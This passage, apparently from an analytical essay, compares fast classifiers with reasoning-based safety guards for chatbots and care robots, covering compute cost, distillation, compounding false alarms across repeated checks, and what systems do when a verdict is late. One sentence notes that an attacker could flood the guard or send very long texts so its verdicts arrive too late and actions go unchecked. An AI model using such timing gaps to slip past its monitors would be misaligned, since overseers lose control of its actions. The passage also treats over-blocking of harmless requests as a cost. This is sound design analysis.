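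The reasoning guard did much worse when Na allowed few false alarms. At thresholds where each guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and GuardReasoner's 1B version caught 10.1%. GuardReasoner tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so an operator cannot easily separate its doubtful cases from its certain ones.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation that a reasoning guard does. But this assumes that the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole text for every token it writes, whereas language model software normally stores those calculations. With stored calculations, the difference would be only about fivefold for a 512-token text and 262 tokens of reasoning, the average for GuardReasoner's 1B version in Liu and colleagues' test. The difference in delay would be larger, because the reasoning guard has to write its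 reasoning one token at a time.

### Deliberating in advance

The best argument for reasoning at run time is that it can handle cases nobody anticipated. Suppose a hospital decides that its chatbot may discuss test results with a patient's registered carer, but only if the patient has not objected since their last appointment. A guard that reads the policy can apply the new rule immediately, whereas a trained classifier enforces the old one until someone collects new examples and retrains it.

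OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for situations like this, where the harm is new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or there are too few examples to train one. Na's results don't contradict this, because Na tested guards on familiar kinds of harm with fixed labels. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that involve several steps, combined rules or looking up facts, and the hospital's rule involves all three.

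The reply is that designers can do much of the deliberation beforehand. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) describes a simulated agent that repeatedly met the same ten situations. One version compared the outcomes of all its actions every time. Another compared them only until it found the best action for a situation, then saved that action as a rule. Over 300 decisions, both versions learned to choose the best actions, but the version that saved rules used a twentieth of the computation.

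The saving depends on situations recurring exactly. The agent also learned the outcomes by trying every action, including the worst ones, which a care robot could not safely do.

Developers of guards use a similar method called *distillation*, in which a fast model learns from a slower one. REALGUARD learned from GuardReasoner's written reasoning, and its training gradually replaced that text with internal steps. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes another such guard, which scored higher than the reasoning model it learned from in six of nine comparisons. Very small models can also come close to large ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that scored within 1.4 points of the best of the much larger guards it was compared with.

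Retraining may not require much data either. Trained on a quarter of the examples, about 32,000, LeanGuard scored 81.43, almost as high as GuardReasoner's 1B version trained on all of them. A hospital could have a slow model label conversations under the new policy overnight, then train a fast classifier on those labels. But the classifier would also learn the slow model's mistakes, and it might fail on cases the conversations did not cover.

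The evidence therefore favours fast classifiers for settled norms with many examples, and reasoning for new norms and unusual cases. OpenAI combines the two, with Safety Reasoner as the second tier of its monitors for biological risks and self-harm. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and more reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. In some launches, this reasoning used up to 16% of total computation. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user continues, so a harmful answer may appear before OpenAI can intervene.

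None of these benchmarks measures how well a guard resolves a conflict between duties, such as whether to break a patient's confidence.

### False alarms over many checks

Fast checks make it practical to check more often, but each check is another chance to block something harmless. Suppose a guard wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless texts each time it runs. If its errors are independent, a harmless answer passes all *n* checks with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

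1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With a false alarm rate of 0.5% and 16 checks, this is 1 − 0.995^16, or about 7.7%:

| False alarm rate per check | 1 check | 16 checks | 160 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 14.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 55.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 14.9% | 80.0% |

A guard that checks an answer 16 times must raise a false alarm in no more than about one check in 3,200 to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole answer at 0.5%.

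False alarms matter even more when harm is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the guard catches 90% of harmful answers. At a false alarm rate of 7.7% per answer, it raises about 77 false alarms per 1,000 answers, and only about one warning in 86 is correct. At a rate of 0.5%, about one warning in seven is correct.

Real checks are not independent, because a guard that rereads an answer after each sentence sees mostly the same text. A guard that is misled once by the word "kill" in a computing question will probably be misled again, just as one that accepts the opening will probably accept the next sentence. If the errors were identical at every check, 16 checks would have the same false alarm rate as one. At the example's 0.5% per check, the true rate for the whole answer must therefore be between 0.5% and 8%, and only a test on complete answers can narrow that range. SentGuard's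 7.4% comes from such a test, so an operator should not multiply it by the number of checks.

For the same reason, running the same guard again may not help much. Na's reasoning guard almost always repeated its verdict, so a second run would confirm most of its mistakes. By contrast, if two independent checks each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless texts, both will flag only one in 40,000. A different kind of guard is therefore more useful, because it tends to make different errors. But if either guard can block an answer, the second adds most of its false alarms to the first's.

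Agents have the same problem over long tasks. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Claude Code's auto mode did in Anthropic's test, an agent that takes 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, assuming independent errors.

### When the verdict does not arrive in time

Even a quick check is sometimes late. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier with a median delay of 41 ms and a 99th percentile of 326 ms. If a service allowed it 100 ms, at least 1% of requests would have no verdict in time. A robot may have less time. The hypothetical robot arm has 7 ms per cycle for a check, and GuardReasoner's 792 ms would last almost 40 cycles. Even the fastest guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* takes 7.8 ms, which is slightly too long.

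Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system does when a verdict misses its deadline. If the system allows the action by default, it keeps working, but the action goes ahead unchecked. An attacker could exploit this by sending very long texts or flooding the module with requests until its verdicts come too late.

If the system blocks by default, it refuses every harmless request whose verdict is late. If 1% of verdicts were late, it would refuse about 1% of harmless requests for this reason alone, which is 20 times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest classifiers on real traffic.

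A third option is for the designers to choose a *safe fallback action* beforehand, such as slowing down or calling a nurse. The fallback must be permissible in the current situation, and the system must be able to start it without waiting for another check. A shield can provide such actions because, as long as its model is correct, every state in its winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent safe.

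The system can also offer a *degraded service* until the module reaches a verdict. A robot might move at walking pace and carry only light objects, and a chatbot might give general information but no personal advice. This keeps some of the benefit while reducing the harm an unchecked action could do.

To choose between allowing and stopping, suppose the unchecked action is wrong with probability *q* and would then do harm *H*, while stopping does harm *S*. Stopping is better if

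*qH* > *S*.

Stopping is nearly always right when *S* is close to zero, as when a chatbot delays a joke, but it may be the worse choice when *S* is large. The system should estimate *q* from late cases only, since a check may be slow because the text is long or the situation is complicated. The formula puts different harms on a single scale, as the consequence engine's scores do.

### When stopping does harm

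Suppose a care robot is helping a patient stand up from a chair. Halfway up, the patient says "wait", and the ethics module has 100 ms to decide whether the robot may continue. If the verdict is late, continuing may force the patient to move against their will, but cutting power to the robot's arms may cause a fall. A better fallback is to hold the patient steady for a moment and then lower them slowly into the chair.

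Lindner and colleagues' definitions help explain why stopping is not always neutral. A robot that never acts satisfies the do-no-harm principle, because its actions cause no harm. It can still violate Asimov's first law, which also forbids a robot to let avoidable harm happen. But once the robot has lifted the patient halfway, letting go violates even the do-no-harm principle, because the patient would not have fallen if the robot had not lifted them. The robot can therefore wait before the lift, but its fallback has to change as the action progresses.

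A chatbot can also do harm by stopping partway through an answer. Suppose a user writes that their father has taken a double dose of heart tablets and feels faint. The service releases the answer in chunks, and a guard checks each one. It approves "He can take his next tablet," but its verdict on "but only after a doctor has agreed" is late. If the service blocks the rest by default, the user sees only the first half of the sentence, which is dangerous advice. Waiting for complete sentences would prevent this mistake, but the service could still block a warning in the next sentence.

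Replacing the answer with "I can't help with that" removes the dangerous fragment but gives the user no help in an emergency. The service could instead show a message telling the user to ignore the unfinished answer and call the emergency number now. If doctors approve the message in advance, it needs no check at run time and can appear immediately. But if it also appears when the verdict is late on a routine question, such as one about vitamins, users may learn to ignore it.
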